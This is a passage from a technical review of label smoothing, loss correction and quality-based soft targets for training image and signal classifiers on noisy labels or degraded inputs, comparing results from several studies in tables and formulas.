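| 10% | −0.15 | 86.99% | 87.79% | 88.00% |
| 20% | −0.36 | 85.67% | 86.80% | 87.75% |
| 30% | −0.67 | 83.47% | 85.24% | 87.21% |
| 40% | −1.14 | 81.04% | 82.39% | 86.43% |

At three noise rates, the formula's α was the best of those tested, and at the fourth it was within 0.05 points of the best. Positive smoothing did worse than hard labels at every noise rate.

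### Do the two studies conflict?

The image results are less tidy. Wei and colleagues give the best test accuracy that each method achieved:

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Hard labels | Positive smoothing | Negative smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 86.45% | 90.24% | 89.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 82.72% | 83.78% | 84.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 74.04% | 75.01% | 77.82% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 48.20% | 55.17% | 58.47% |
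| CIFAR-100, 60% | 38.27% | 41.63% | 46.58% |

Both studies found that positive smoothing improves on hard labels at 20% noise, the rate that Lukasik and colleagues tested. Wei and colleagues also found that negative smoothing works better than positive smoothing at higher rates. The advantage of positive over negative smoothing at 20% is uncertain, because choosing the best result favours settings that vary a lot between runs. When averaged over runs, the best positive and negative amounts gave nearly the same results, at 88.88% and 88.94%.

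Even a tie is hard to reconcile with the formula. With ten classes and 20% noise, the formula gives a positive amount of smoothing only if α* is above 0.22, but in the study's own tests on clean CIFAR-10 the best amount was −0.4. The formula describes average targets, so it leaves out the regularisation that Lukasik and colleagues consider the main benefit. Their results also support negative smoothing. Backward correction with α = 0.8 is equivalent to smoothing with α = −4, apart from the scale of the loss, and backward correction beat hard labels when its α was large like this. Both positive and strongly negative smoothing can therefore be better than hard labels on the same noisy images.

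Negative smoothing also needs a particular training schedule. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, α = −0.8 reached 22.63% accuracy when applied from the start. It reached 57.45% when the network first trained on hard labels for 120 epochs, then switched to negative labels with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Starting with negative labels makes the network overconfident before it has learned which patterns are reliable.

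The schedule probably also explains some of the gain over hard labels. After the same warm-up, α = 0.4 gave 54.36% and α = −0.4 gave 56.97%. Hard labels (α = 0) should score near these under equal conditions, but they averaged 48.03% in the study. The comparison between positive and negative smoothing is fairer, and there the best negative amount led by about four points.

The difference between positive and negative smoothing is smaller when the errors come from real annotators. On the version of CIFAR-10 with 40% human error, hard labels reached 77.69%, positive smoothing 82.76% and negative smoothing 82.99%. On Clothing1M the figures were 68.94%, 73.44% and 74.24%. The sign of α mattered only on CIFAR-100 with human labels, where positive smoothing reached 55.84% and negative smoothing 58.59%. On the artificial noise, a method that holds the network to its early predictions did much better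 than either kind of smoothing, reaching 88.86% on CIFAR-10 with 60% wrong labels.

Lukasik and colleagues also got better results with targets that differ from picture to picture. They trained one network on smoothed noisy labels and used its predictions as the targets for a second network. With 20% noise, the second network reached 64.48% on CIFAR-100 and 86.95% on CIFAR-10, about three to four points more than smoothing alone.

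### Perfect knowledge of the error rates

In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) gave forward correction the true T to test whether poor estimates of T explain the weak results of loss correction, as researchers often claim. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose above that of hard labels early in training, but then fell until the two were level.

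The gradient explains both phases. Forward correction acts like training on a softened label whose entry for class k is

q(k) = T_kỹ p(k) / Σ_j T_jỹ p(j)

where ỹ is the recorded label and p is the model's current prediction. This is the ideal soft label from the previous section, with the model's own prediction in place of the true class probabilities. Unlike label smoothing, it softens each example by a different amount.

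Suppose a clear picture of a dog is labelled "cat", again with 30% flips. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the target for "dog" is 0.27/0.34, or 0.79. The false label then pushes the prediction down with a gradient of only 0.11, compared with 0.9 for a hard label. But if the network has started to memorise the label and gives "dog" only 0.1, the target drops to 0.05, and the correction pushes the prediction further towards "cat". A network that can fit each example separately reaches its lowest loss under random flips by predicting every recorded label with certainty, as it does with hard labels.

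Feng and colleagues then made memorisation harder by training only a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network. Forward correction improved accuracy, especially at high noise rates. Calibration improved more steadily, as expected when correction mainly changes the average targets. In another test, they trained the whole pretrained network on blends of pairs of images and their labels. This raised the accuracy of forward correction on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise from 46.6% to 64.9%. But blending alone also helps, and their main comparison doesn't include pretraining and blending with hard labels, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed.

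Feng and colleagues did not test smoothing, so these findings change our understanding of loss correction more than our understanding of smoothing. The findings still support the view that regularisation matters at least as much as having the right average target.

### Errors that depend on the input

Most of these experiments flipped labels without regard to the individual image, but real annotators make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a statistical test confirming that the errors in Clothing1M depend on the input, and notes that most theory of loss correction assumes they do not.

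Uneven error rates are a problem for any method that treats all labels alike. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of ordinary photographs and 40% of unusual ones, and a fifth of the photographs are unusual. The overall error rate is then 12%. With two classes, the average targets for the true class are as follows.

| Treatment | Ordinary photographs | Unusual photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.95 | 0.60 |
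| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Backward correction at the overall rate of 12% | 1.09 | 0.63 |
| Backward correction at each group's own rate | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Smoothing lowers the reliable labels more than the unreliable ones. Using the same correction for every photograph overshoots on the ordinary ones, pushing their average target above 1 so that the loss has no minimum, and barely helps the unusual ones. Correcting both groups properly requires a separate amount for each.

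If annotators mislabel some kind of photograph more than half the time, the average target for the true class falls below 0.5, and no positive α can raise it above 0.5 again. Zhu and colleagues prove that no other method can reliably correct this from the noisy labels alone without further assumptions. If the noise changes the most likely class on a share s of inputs, the worst-case excess error of any learning rule is at least s(K − 1)/K, however large the training set. For two classes and s = 10%, this is 5%. Ordinary training that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most 10%, plus a term that shrinks with more data, so its guarantee is already close to the best possible. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for two classes.

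These are worst-case results for models that do not simply memorise the data, and another method may still do better on a particular dataset. More recent theory has not removed the basic obstacle. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) allows error rates to vary with the input, but assumes that the two classes' error rates sum to less than 1 for every input, so that a label always carries some information about the true class.

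How often similar examples occur also matters. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, proves that for a network that memorises its labels, loss correction very probably helps on common kinds of input but has a substantial chance of doing harm on rare ones. Suppose only three similar pictures show a certain breed of dog, and each label is wrong with probability 0.3. The chance that at least two labels are wrong is 22%. If exactly two are wrong, the average hard target for "dog" is 0.33. Backward correction lowers it to 0.08, while smoothing with α = 0.2 raises it slightly to 0.37. With a hundred such pictures, wrong labels would almost never be in the majority, and the correction would bring the average close to 1. Liu finds that smoothing can sometimes do better than loss correction even when the correction uses the true error rates. Liu also notes that rare inputs may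 well have the highest error rates, because they are harder to recognise.

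## How can a measured input quality set the amount of softening?

Choosing how much to soften each example's label requires an estimate of how much to trust that example. This is difficult when labels may be wrong, because we rarely know the error rate for a given kind of input. It is easier when inputs are degraded, because someone who blurs or crops a photograph knows how much they changed it and can compare the result with the original. The label is still correct, but the photograph now provides weaker evidence for it.

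Training sets contain many such inputs, because most image classifiers learn from randomly altered copies of their training pictures. This technique, data augmentation, normally gives each copy the original's hard label, even if the alteration has removed most of the object.

### From a score to a target

The usual recipe starts with a score s between 0 and 1 for how much of the input has survived. A function T turns the score into p, the probability that stays on the given label, and the other K − 1 classes share the rest equally. This is the same as softening towards the uniform distribution with

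α_i = (1 − p) × K / (K − 1)

The target probability p for the correct class should not fall below chance level, 1/K, where α_i is 1 and all classes are equally likely. With ten classes and p = 0.05, each of the other classes would get 0.106, and training on this target would teach the model that the correct class is the least likely.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, build this floor into a family of curves for cropped pictures:

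p = 1 − (1 − p_min)(1 − v)^k

Here v is the share of the picture still visible, p_min is the chance level and k sets the shape of the curve. Substituting p into the previous formula gives a softening amount of (1 − v)^k. With 100 classes, k = 2 and half the picture visible, p is 1 − 0.99 × 0.25, or about 0.75.

| Share of the picture visible | p with k = 1 | p with k = 2 | p with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
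| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The general shape of the curve comes from a study of human vision, in which people recognised objects well until about half of the object was hidden, and then their accuracy fell quickly to chance. A curve with k = 2 has roughly this shape.

The right curve depends on the purpose of the softening. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) softens the labels of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. The goal is for the model to have low confidence on such inputs so that a user can reject them. The softening amount reaches 0.65 at a tenth of the largest alteration, where the k = 2 curve would give 0.01. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction, using a score inferred from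 the model to soften the clearest examples most.

### Does a degraded picture need a softened label?

A correct label on a degraded picture doesn't bias the model, so it may not need softening. If 100 similar silhouettes show 80 dogs and 20 cats, a model that treats them alike already learns from hard labels to predict 0.8 for dog. Setting p = 0.8 because people identify such silhouettes correctly 80% of the time would lower the average target for dog to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, because the softening counts the same uncertainty twice.

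This problem disappears when a picture has no evidence of its class left. If half the blank pictures in a set come from dogs and half from cats, both their hard and softened labels average 0.5 for each class. Softening then only removes the random variation between labels, which a network might otherwise memorise.

In between, softening has to reduce memorisation enough to offset the double counting. This favours curves that keep the label almost hard until most of the evidence is gone, such as those with k = 2 or more.

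### Image similarity as the score

*Image Quality Assessment Guided Deep Neural Networks Training* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) applies the recipe to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It uses SSIM directly as p. SSIM is a standard measure of how well a distorted image preserves the structure of the original, and it equals 1 when the two are identical. For a picture with an SSIM of 0.6, the target is therefore 0.6 for the labeled class and about 0.044 for each of the other nine. The method allows p to fall below chance level, which is 0.1 for ten classes. It also uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, though both losses are lowest when the prediction equals the target.

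The researchers damaged pictures with blur, noise or JPEG compression, each at three strengths. In the mixed training sets, 60% of the pictures in each epoch were undamaged, 30% had mild or medium damage and 10% had the strongest damage. The table compares three networks: one trained only on undamaged pictures and two trained on a mixture with all three kinds of damage.

| Test pictures | Undamaged training set, hard labels | Mixed training set, hard labels | Mixed training set, softened labels |
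|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| Mild blur | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.773 |
| Strongest blur | 0.436 | 0.721 | 0.738 |
| Strongest noise | 0.392 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Mild JPEG compression | 0.600 | 0.721 | 0.726 |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 0.391 | 0.599 | 0.585 |

Adding damaged pictures with hard labels greatly improved accuracy on damaged test pictures but lowered it by 2.7 points on undamaged ones. Softening the labels recovered 2.3 of those points and improved accuracy on most of the damaged pictures. Of the ten kinds of test picture, only those with the strongest JPEG compression had lower accuracy with softened labels than with hard ones.

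The networks trained on a single kind of damage show a similar pattern. Softening slightly lowered their accuracy on the strongest level of the damage they had trained on, from 0.751 to 0.749 for blur, from 0.749 to 0.743 for noise and from 0.607 to 0.590 for JPEG compression. It raised all three networks' accuracy on undamaged pictures, by 1.3 to 3.8 points. The losses may occur because a lower target trains the network less strongly to find the evidence left in a badly damaged picture. However, the paper gives one result per network, and with 10,000 test pictures a difference of less than about a point could be due to chance.

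The network trained only on undamaged pictures resembles a model trained after filtering, but it trained on clean versions of all 50,000 training pictures, while a filter that deleted the damaged ones from the mixture would leave 30,000. A filtered model would therefore probably score below 0.794 on undamaged pictures. It would still do badly on damaged ones, because it would not have trained on any.

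Chen and colleagues also report the networks' confidence in the correct class for four example pictures. On one of them, the confidence of the network trained on blurred pictures with hard labels was above 0.999 at every level of blur. With softened labels, confidence fell from 0.99 on the undamaged picture to 0.80, 0.69 and 0.68 as the blur increased.

### Cropping and the visible share

Soft Augmentation, the method Liu and colleagues built on their curve, takes the score from the alteration itself. Training on CIFAR-100 normally shifts each 32 × 32 picture by up to four pixels in each direction, which leaves at least 77% of it visible. A ResNet-18, a small image network, had an error rate of 20.80% with these standard shifts. Allowing shifts of up to 16 pixels while keeping the hard labels raised the error by 2.19 percentage points.

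The researchers then drew the shifts from a bell curve, so most were moderate but a few removed nearly the whole picture. They compared hard labels, label smoothing and labels softened according to how much of the picture was still visible. They also tried using p to reduce each example's weight in the loss.

| Training | Reduction in error, in points |
|---|---|
| New shifts, hard labels | about 0.4 |
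| New shifts, label smoothing with the best fixed α | about 1.3 |
| New shifts, target softened by the visible share | about 2 |
| New shifts, target softened and loss down-weighted | 2.5 |

Label smoothing, which requires no measurement, therefore gave more than half the gain from softening. Fitting the target to each picture added about 0.7 points, and down-weighting added about 0.5 more. They also tested down-weighting with hard labels, but combining it with the fitted soft targets gave the lowest error, 18.31%, and they used that combination in their later experiments.

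Combining softening with weighting lowers both the target and the weight for badly cropped pictures. With 20% of the picture visible, the target for the label and the weight are both 0.37. If the model already gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, softening alone produces a gradient of 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53 on its logit, and the weight reduces this to about 0.20. This may explain why adding weights helped, since without them softened examples produce large gradients when the model is confident in the label.

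The method also reduced error on larger datasets, but by less. On ImageNet, it lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 22.62% to 21.66% and the error of the deeper ResNet-101 from 20.91% to 20.63%. Liu and colleagues used k = 2 throughout rather than tuning the curve to each dataset.

Calibration improved more clearly. The ECE of the ResNet-50 fell from 0.051 to 0.032 on ImageNet, and from 0.099 to 0.032 on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes. RandAugment, an augmentation method that applies random combinations of alterations and keeps the hard labels, reached 0.041 on ImageNet and 0.088 on ImageNet-V2. Using both methods lowered the ECE on ImageNet further, to 0.028, and left it at 0.032 on ImageNet-V2.

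The paper's best-known calibration result is a reduction in ECE from 0.049 to 0.018 on CIFAR-100. The network with the lower ECE used both Soft Augmentation and TrivialAugment, another method that applies random alterations. The other network used neither, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from softening.

The researchers also covered parts of ImageNet test pictures with square patches. With 80% of the picture covered, the standard ResNet-50 identified 3.42% of the pictures correctly, and one trained with both Soft Augmentation and RandAugment identified 18.98%. Each method also helped on its own. But Soft Augmentation shows the network many more incomplete pictures during training, which could improve recognition even with hard labels.

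A smaller experiment used random pixel noise instead of cropping. Noise with hard labels left the CIFAR-100 error almost unchanged, at 20.68%, while noise with softening reduced it to 19.20%. This is close to the 19.47% from ordinary label smoothing, so the average amount of softening may have mattered more than matching it to the noise.

Liu and colleagues state three assumptions behind their curve. The visible share must determine how much information is left, the original label must be certain, and one curve must fit all pictures. They point out that the last assumption isn't strictly true, because a tiger may be recognisable from a small patch of stripes while a visible piece of a cloak could belong to almost any garment. Their method also spreads the lost probability evenly, although a half-hidden truck is more likely to be another vehicle than an animal. The second assumption excludes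 wrong labels, so if an annotator has mislabelled a fully visible picture, the method trains on the wrong label at full strength.

### Different measures of quality disagree

An exact measurement can still be a poor guide to the right target. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Krothapalli and Abbott (2020) set the label's target probability, p, to the share of the crop that the object fills, which they calculated from rectangles that annotators drew around the objects. If a crop misses the dog entirely, the label "dog" gets a target of zero and the other classes share the probability equally. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this is almost the same as a uniform target.

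This solves the problem of crops that contain no object. When the researchers blanked out the objects in the test pictures, average confidence was 0.30 after training with hard labels and 0.02 after training with their targets. However, objects fill only 49% of the average ImageNet test picture, and targets of around 0.5 are much too low for such pictures, because a dog that fills half the frame is easy to recognise.

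| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.680 | 0.076 |
| Label smoothing | 0.687 | 0.046 |
| Target equal to the object's share | 0.648 | 0.182 |
| One quarter of that target, three quarters hard label | 0.684 | 0.052 |

The higher ECE comes from underconfidence. Krothapalli and Abbott accept this because they want confidence to reflect the size of the object, but such confidence would mislead a user who needs the probability that a prediction is right. The mixture in the last row gives a target of 0.875 when the object fills half the picture, and its target never falls below 0.75. It avoids the loss of accuracy and most of the underconfidence, but does no better than label smoothing on accuracy or ECE.

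*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of turning the strength of an alteration into a target. The value of p comes from human accuracy in vision studies, the accuracy of an already trained model, image-similarity measures such as SSIM, or a power curve like that of Liu and colleagues. For rotated pictures, the four methods gave clearly different targets at the same angle.

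The similarity measures also gave conflicting results. Some matched human and model accuracy reasonably well when the alteration moved or rotated the picture, while SSIM and two others worked better for changes of colour. A pixel-based comparison can fail on an upside-down cup because few pixels match the original, although people can still see that it is a cup. No single measure gave sensible results for every alteration, so the researchers left similarity out of their training experiments. SSIM may have suited Chen and colleagues better because blur, noise and compression leave every part of the picture in place.

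Human and model accuracy have limitations too. The researchers found no suitable human data for four of the alterations, and they had to use results on rotation for slanted pictures and on contrast for brightness. Their model had never trained on the alterations it was tested on, so it could fail because a picture looked unfamiliar, even if the picture still contained all the evidence needed to classify it. Softening the label in that case makes the new model less likely to learn something it could have learned.

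### Mixing many kinds of alteration

In their main experiments, Siedel and colleagues tested whether softening still helps when training already uses many kinds of alteration. For each picture, TrivialAugment randomly picks one of 14 types of alteration, including rotation, shifting and changes of colour, and usually a random strength. They softened the labels according to the type and strength chosen. They then measured accuracy on ordinary test pictures and robustness, meaning average accuracy on pictures with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths.

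The power curve needs a floor, and two were tried. With a floor at chance level, the most strongly altered examples get a uniform target. With a floor of 0.7, the label loses about 0.1 on average if all strengths are equally likely, because the average squared strength is then one third, and a third of 0.3 is 0.1. TinyImageNet, in the table below, is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

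| Labels used with TrivialAugment | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 robustness | TinyImageNet accuracy | TinyImageNet robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80.20% | 62.55% | 65.44% | 31.02% |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 80.30% | 63.31% | 65.52% | 32.56% |
| Softened, human accuracy | 80.16% | 62.74% | 64.90% | 30.20% |
| Softened, model accuracy | 79.70% | 62.73% | 64.02% | 30.64% |
| Softened, floor at 0.7 | 80.37% | 62.35% | 65.08% | 30.38% |
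| Softened, floor at chance | 79.66% | 60.01% | 63.95% | 26.42% |

None of the measured targets clearly improved on hard labels, and the small gains were within the variation between five runs. The floor at chance reduced robustness on TinyImageNet by 4.6 points, more than this variation. Label smoothing, which ignores the strength of the alteration, had the best robustness on both datasets.

Softening helped when the researchers trained with a single type of alteration. As they added more types, the benefit shrank and then became a loss, especially in robustness. Even softening only the three types that had benefited most did not improve on plain TrivialAugment. The researchers suggest that varied alterations already prevent overfitting, and that very soft labels on strongly altered pictures stop the model from learning to recognise them. The second explanation would also fit the losses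 that Chen and colleagues saw at the strongest levels of damage.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the benefit was clearer when they mixed several kinds of damage. Their figures partly support this. Networks trained on one kind of damage, then tested on that kind and on undamaged pictures, gained an average of about 0.5 points for blur, 0.6 for noise and 1.0 for JPEG compression. The network trained on all three gained an average of 1.0 points over all ten tests.

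The difference between the studies probably comes from the rest of the training. Chen and colleagues used no other augmentation, and their small network reached only 79% on CIFAR-10, so anything that reduced overfitting could help it a lot. The network of Siedel and colleagues already reached 96.6% with hard labels. The three kinds of damage (blur, noise and compression) are also far less varied than the 14 kinds of alteration, and all three remove evidence, whereas rotating a picture may remove very little.

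Single alterations gave more encouraging but mixed results. Liu and colleagues' softened cropping raised accuracy from 76.58% to 78.01% on CIFAR-100 and from 60.62% to 62.06% on TinyImageNet, but robustness fell from 46.10% to 43.49% and from 21.95% to 19.96%, respectively. More aggressive cropping may be partly responsible, because training on incomplete pictures doesn't teach a network to handle noise or blur.

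On CIFAR-100, softening also helped with random erasing, which covers a rectangle of the picture. It beat hard labels at every setting tried for how often to erase and how large the rectangle could be, and its advantage grew as the erasing became more aggressive. With the best settings for each, accuracy was 76.21% with softening and 75.69% with hard labels. On TinyImageNet, with the settings reused from CIFAR-100, softening reduced accuracy from 60.52% to 60.05%.

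When noise covered the whole picture, softening barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-100 (68.70% compared with 68.85%). This conflicts with the gain Liu and colleagues found. The two groups used different curves and noise levels, and only the earlier study compared softening with ordinary label smoothing. They also disagree about down-weighting, as Siedel and colleagues saw no benefit from it.

When several alterations affect the same picture, their targets must also be combined. Siedel and colleagues multiplied them, so three alterations that each justified a target of 0.75 would give a combined target of only 0.42. On TinyImageNet, adding cropping and erasing to TrivialAugment raised accuracy by 0.85 points with hard labels and 1.54 with softened ones. Adding noise over a small patch as well reduced the gain with hard labels to 0.83 points and turned the gain with softened labels into a loss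 of 0.14. The researchers suspect that multiplying the targets softened the labels too much.

### Noise in a received signal

Softening labels by measured input quality can also apply to signals other than images. In *Latent-attention Based Transformer for Near ML Polar Decoding in Short-code Regime*, Zhu, Xu and You (2025) trained a neural network to recover short messages from noisy radio signals. The sender adds redundant bits to the message and transmits each bit as +1 or −1, and the channel adds random noise. Training uses simulated noise, so its exact value is known for every example. Strong noise can make a signal look like it came from a different message, but the label still records the bits the sender transmitted.

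Their softening depends on how improbable the noise is. If N is the number of transmitted bits and f(n) the probability density of the noise n, they calculate

w = 1 − (1/N) log f(n)

and move a probability of 0.1 × tanh(w) from the correct value of each bit to the other value. The function tanh approaches 1 as w grows, so the correct value always keeps at least 0.9. This is far above the chance level of 0.5 for a bit.

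In practice, the amount barely changes from one example to the next. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula moves a probability of 0.084 when the noise is zero, 0.094 when every bit is off by one standard deviation, and 0.100 when every bit is off by three. This is close to label smoothing with a fixed amount.

The researchers also multiply the loss by w, which rises from about 1.2 to 5.7 over the same range, so noisier examples count more, whereas Soft Augmentation makes degraded pictures count less. They do this to train the decoder on rare, difficult signals near the boundary between two messages, which is also why they generate strong noise far more often than it occurs in a real channel.

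The full decoder came close to the best possible error rate for short messages. A version without softening or the special sampling of strong noise did much worse, and even did worse than a simple conventional decoder. Because that version lacked both, the comparison doesn't show how much the softening contributed.

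## How can the softening be set when quality must be inferred?

Most training sets carry no record of which inputs are damaged or which labels are wrong, so the softening amount α_i has to come from indirect evidence, such as how poorly a partly trained model fits the label, which labels similar examples have, or how much the annotators disagreed. A model's predictions can also supply the distribution r, so that the probability taken from the given label goes to plausible classes instead of being spread evenly, but the model may then train on its own mistakes.

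### Turning a signal into a softening amount

Networks tend to learn simple, correct patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so a mislabelled example usually still has a high loss after a few epochs. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with several methods, including DivideMix, which uses these losses to separate clean examples from doubtful ones. Before each epoch, DivideMix fits a mixture model to the losses of all training examples, treating them as coming from two overlapping groups, one low and one high. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each example belongs to the high-loss group. This probability can also be used directly as α_i.

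Suppose 70% of examples are in the low-loss group, with a mean loss of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the rest are in the high-loss group, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If both groups are normally distributed, α_i is 0.07 at a loss of 1.0, 0.69 at 1.5 and 0.995 at 2.0. Because α_i changes mostly between losses of 1.0 and 2.0, this softening treats most examples as either clean or worthless.

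Like the trust scores that filters use, the loss can't reliably tell wrong labels from hard examples. Sun and colleagues add that the loss has no upper limit, which makes it difficult to set one cutoff for the whole training set without first running the model on all of it. They replace the loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the prediction and the label and always lies between 0 and 1. Their score for a clean label is one minus the divergence. With a hard label, the score is 0.95 when the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.24 at 0.1. It ranks examples exactly as the loss does, so it can't reliably tell wrong labels from hard examples either.

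The margin is the probability of the strongest rival class minus that of the given class. It can differ between examples that have the same loss. If a model gives the label a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92 whether one rival has 0.55 or six rivals have 0.1 each. The margin is 0.15 in the first case, which suggests a specific mistake, and −0.3 in the second, where the label is still the model's best guess. A simple way to turn a margin u into a softening amount is α_i = (1 + u)/2, which gives 0.58 and 0.35 in these two cases.

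Similar examples provide evidence that depends less on a single prediction. If eight of a picture's ten nearest neighbours have the label "dog" and two have "cat", a "cat" label could get α_i = 0.8, with r pointing to "dog". Sun and colleagues use neighbours more cautiously. They accept an example that would otherwise fail the test for a clean label if all ten neighbours share its label and their average score is high enough. But neighbours are a poor guide to rare classes. If a training set has only three pictures of some breed, each picture's ten nearest neighbours must include at least eight from other classes.

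When several people have labelled an example, the distribution of their votes can serve as the target, with α_i as the share of votes for any label other than the most popular one. Unlike the other signals, votes don't require a trained model, but a few votes give only a rough estimate of how annotators in general would label the example. If 80% of all possible annotators would say "cat" and the rest "dog", three annotators picked at random will all agree 52% of the time, which makes the target a hard label. A common remedy is to add one imaginary vote for every class. With three classes, three "cat" votes then give "cat" a target of 4/6, or 0.67.

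### From fixed to growing trust in the model

The simplest form of label correction is bootstrapping, which Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*. At each step, r is the model's current prediction p for the example, and α is constant throughout training. The method requires no estimate of which classes annotators confuse.

Suppose a picture has the label "cat" and the model assigns probabilities of 0.10 to cat, 0.85 to dog and 0.05 to fox. With α_i = 0.8, the target is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.28 for cat, 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 for dog and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for fox. The table compares this target with a hard label and with uniform softening by the same amount.

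| Target | Cat (given label) | Dog | Fox | Gradient on the dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.85 |
| Softened towards uniform | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 | +0.58 |
| Softened towards the prediction | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.04 | +0.17 |

If the picture really shows a dog, label correction is clearly better, because uniform softening still trains the model strongly against the right answer. If it shows a cat, label correction has replaced a correct label with a mostly wrong one, while uniform softening still gives "cat" the highest probability.

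The gradient also shows what bootstrapping can't do. If training treats the target as a fixed number, the gradient is

p − [(1 − α) y + α p] = (1 − α)(p − y)

which is the hard-label gradient multiplied by 1 − α. Softening towards the current prediction is then the same as down-weighting the example, and with α = 1 it is the same as deleting it. In the table, 0.17 is a fifth of 0.85. The model still moves slightly towards "cat", and any movement towards "dog" has to come from other examples.

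Label correction does more than this if the prediction comes from another model, or if the gradient accounts for the target changing with the prediction. In the second case, the loss includes α times the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model is certain of one class. Training lowers this entropy, which makes the model more confident. In the example, the gradient on the dog logit changes from +0.17 to −0.07, so the training step strengthens the prediction "dog".

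A fixed α gives the model as much influence at the start, when it knows nothing, as at the end. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *ProSelfLC*, therefore calculate it from the training time and the model's confidence:

α_i = g(t) × l(p)

g(t) = 1 / [1 + exp(−B(t/Γ − 0.5))]

l(p) = 1 − H(p) / log K

Here t is the current training step, Γ is the total number of steps, B is a constant that sets how abruptly trust rises, and H(p) is the entropy of the prediction. The time factor g is below one half for the first half of training, so the given label keeps more than half the weight then. The confidence factor l is 0 for a uniform prediction and 1 for a certain one.

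For the cat picture, l is 0.53, so α_i never exceeds 0.53, and even at the end of training the target is about 0.53 for cat and 0.45 for dog. "Dog" would overtake "cat" only if α_i were above 0.57. In an example from the paper, the model gives 0.95 to a class other than the label, α_i is 0.8, and that class gets 0.76 of the target. The formula also depends on the number of classes. If the same three probabilities came from a model with 100 classes and the other 97 were at zero, l would be 0.89 and "dog" could easily overtake "cat".

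Wang and colleagues tested all these targets on CIFAR-100 and Clothing1M. In one test, they picked two similar classes from each of CIFAR-100's 20 groups and swapped 40% of the labels between them, which made 16% of all labels wrong. The other CIFAR-100 tests changed labels at random.

| Training | CIFAR-100, similar classes swapped | CIFAR-100, 40% random | CIFAR-100, 60% random | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
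| Hard labels | 59.5% | 50.1% | 37.9% | 71.8% |
| Label smoothing | 65.0% | 57.2% | 46.5% | 72.6% |
| Bootstrapping, fixed α | 61.0% | 59.0% | 44.8% | 72.3% |
| ProSelfLC | 67.9% | 59.3% | 47.7% | 73.4% |

Growing trust helped most when annotators' errors followed a pattern. With random errors, its lead over the better of the two simpler methods was only 0.3 points at 40% noise and 1.2 points at 60%. Label smoothing beat bootstrapping in three of the four tests, although it can never change which class has the highest target.

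*Rethinking Label Refurbishment* (Lu, Xu and He, 2023) compares label smoothing with bootstrapping. Smoothing made the networks less confident and bootstrapping made them more confident, yet both improved accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with wrong labels. Bootstrapping starts out much like smoothing, because an untrained model's predictions are close to uniform, and the two diverge as the model becomes more certain. Better targets are therefore probably only part of the reason label correction works, since methods with opposite effects on confidence can both slow memorisation.

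### Allowing several labels at once

In the cat example, the evidence rules out "fox" much more clearly than it decides between "cat" and "dog". A set-valued target records only this. If the permitted set is cat and dog, the loss is

−log[p(cat) + p(dog)]

which is 0.05 here because the two probabilities add up to 0.95. The gradient is the same as for a target of 0.11 for cat, 0.89 for dog and 0 for fox, which is the current prediction rescaled to the permitted classes. The target therefore pushes firmly against "fox" and leaves the choice between the others to the rest of the training data. If both "cat" and "dog" are wrong, however, it excludes the true class entirely.

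Sun and colleagues use a softer version for examples that fail their test for a clean label. Their sets contain the five classes to which an averaged copy of the model gives the highest probabilities. The method raises the target probabilities of these classes relative to the others but keeps their order. If the model's predictions for two altered copies of a picture differ strongly, the method treats the picture as belonging to none of the classes. It then uses a negative label, which only lowers the probability of the class that the averaged model rates least likely.

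They compared these treatments on a version of CIFAR-100 in which a fifth of the pictures came from outside the 80 classes in use. Of the remaining labels, they changed either 50% at random or 40% to similar classes. Each column below varies the treatment of one type of flagged example and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. "Softened label" means a label corrected by the averaged model for mislabelled pictures, and a nearly uniform target for pictures from outside the 80 classes.

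| Treatment | Mislabelled, 50% random | Mislabelled, 40% similar | Outsiders, 50% random | Outsiders, 40% similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 59.55% | 60.19% | 59.86% | 60.34% |
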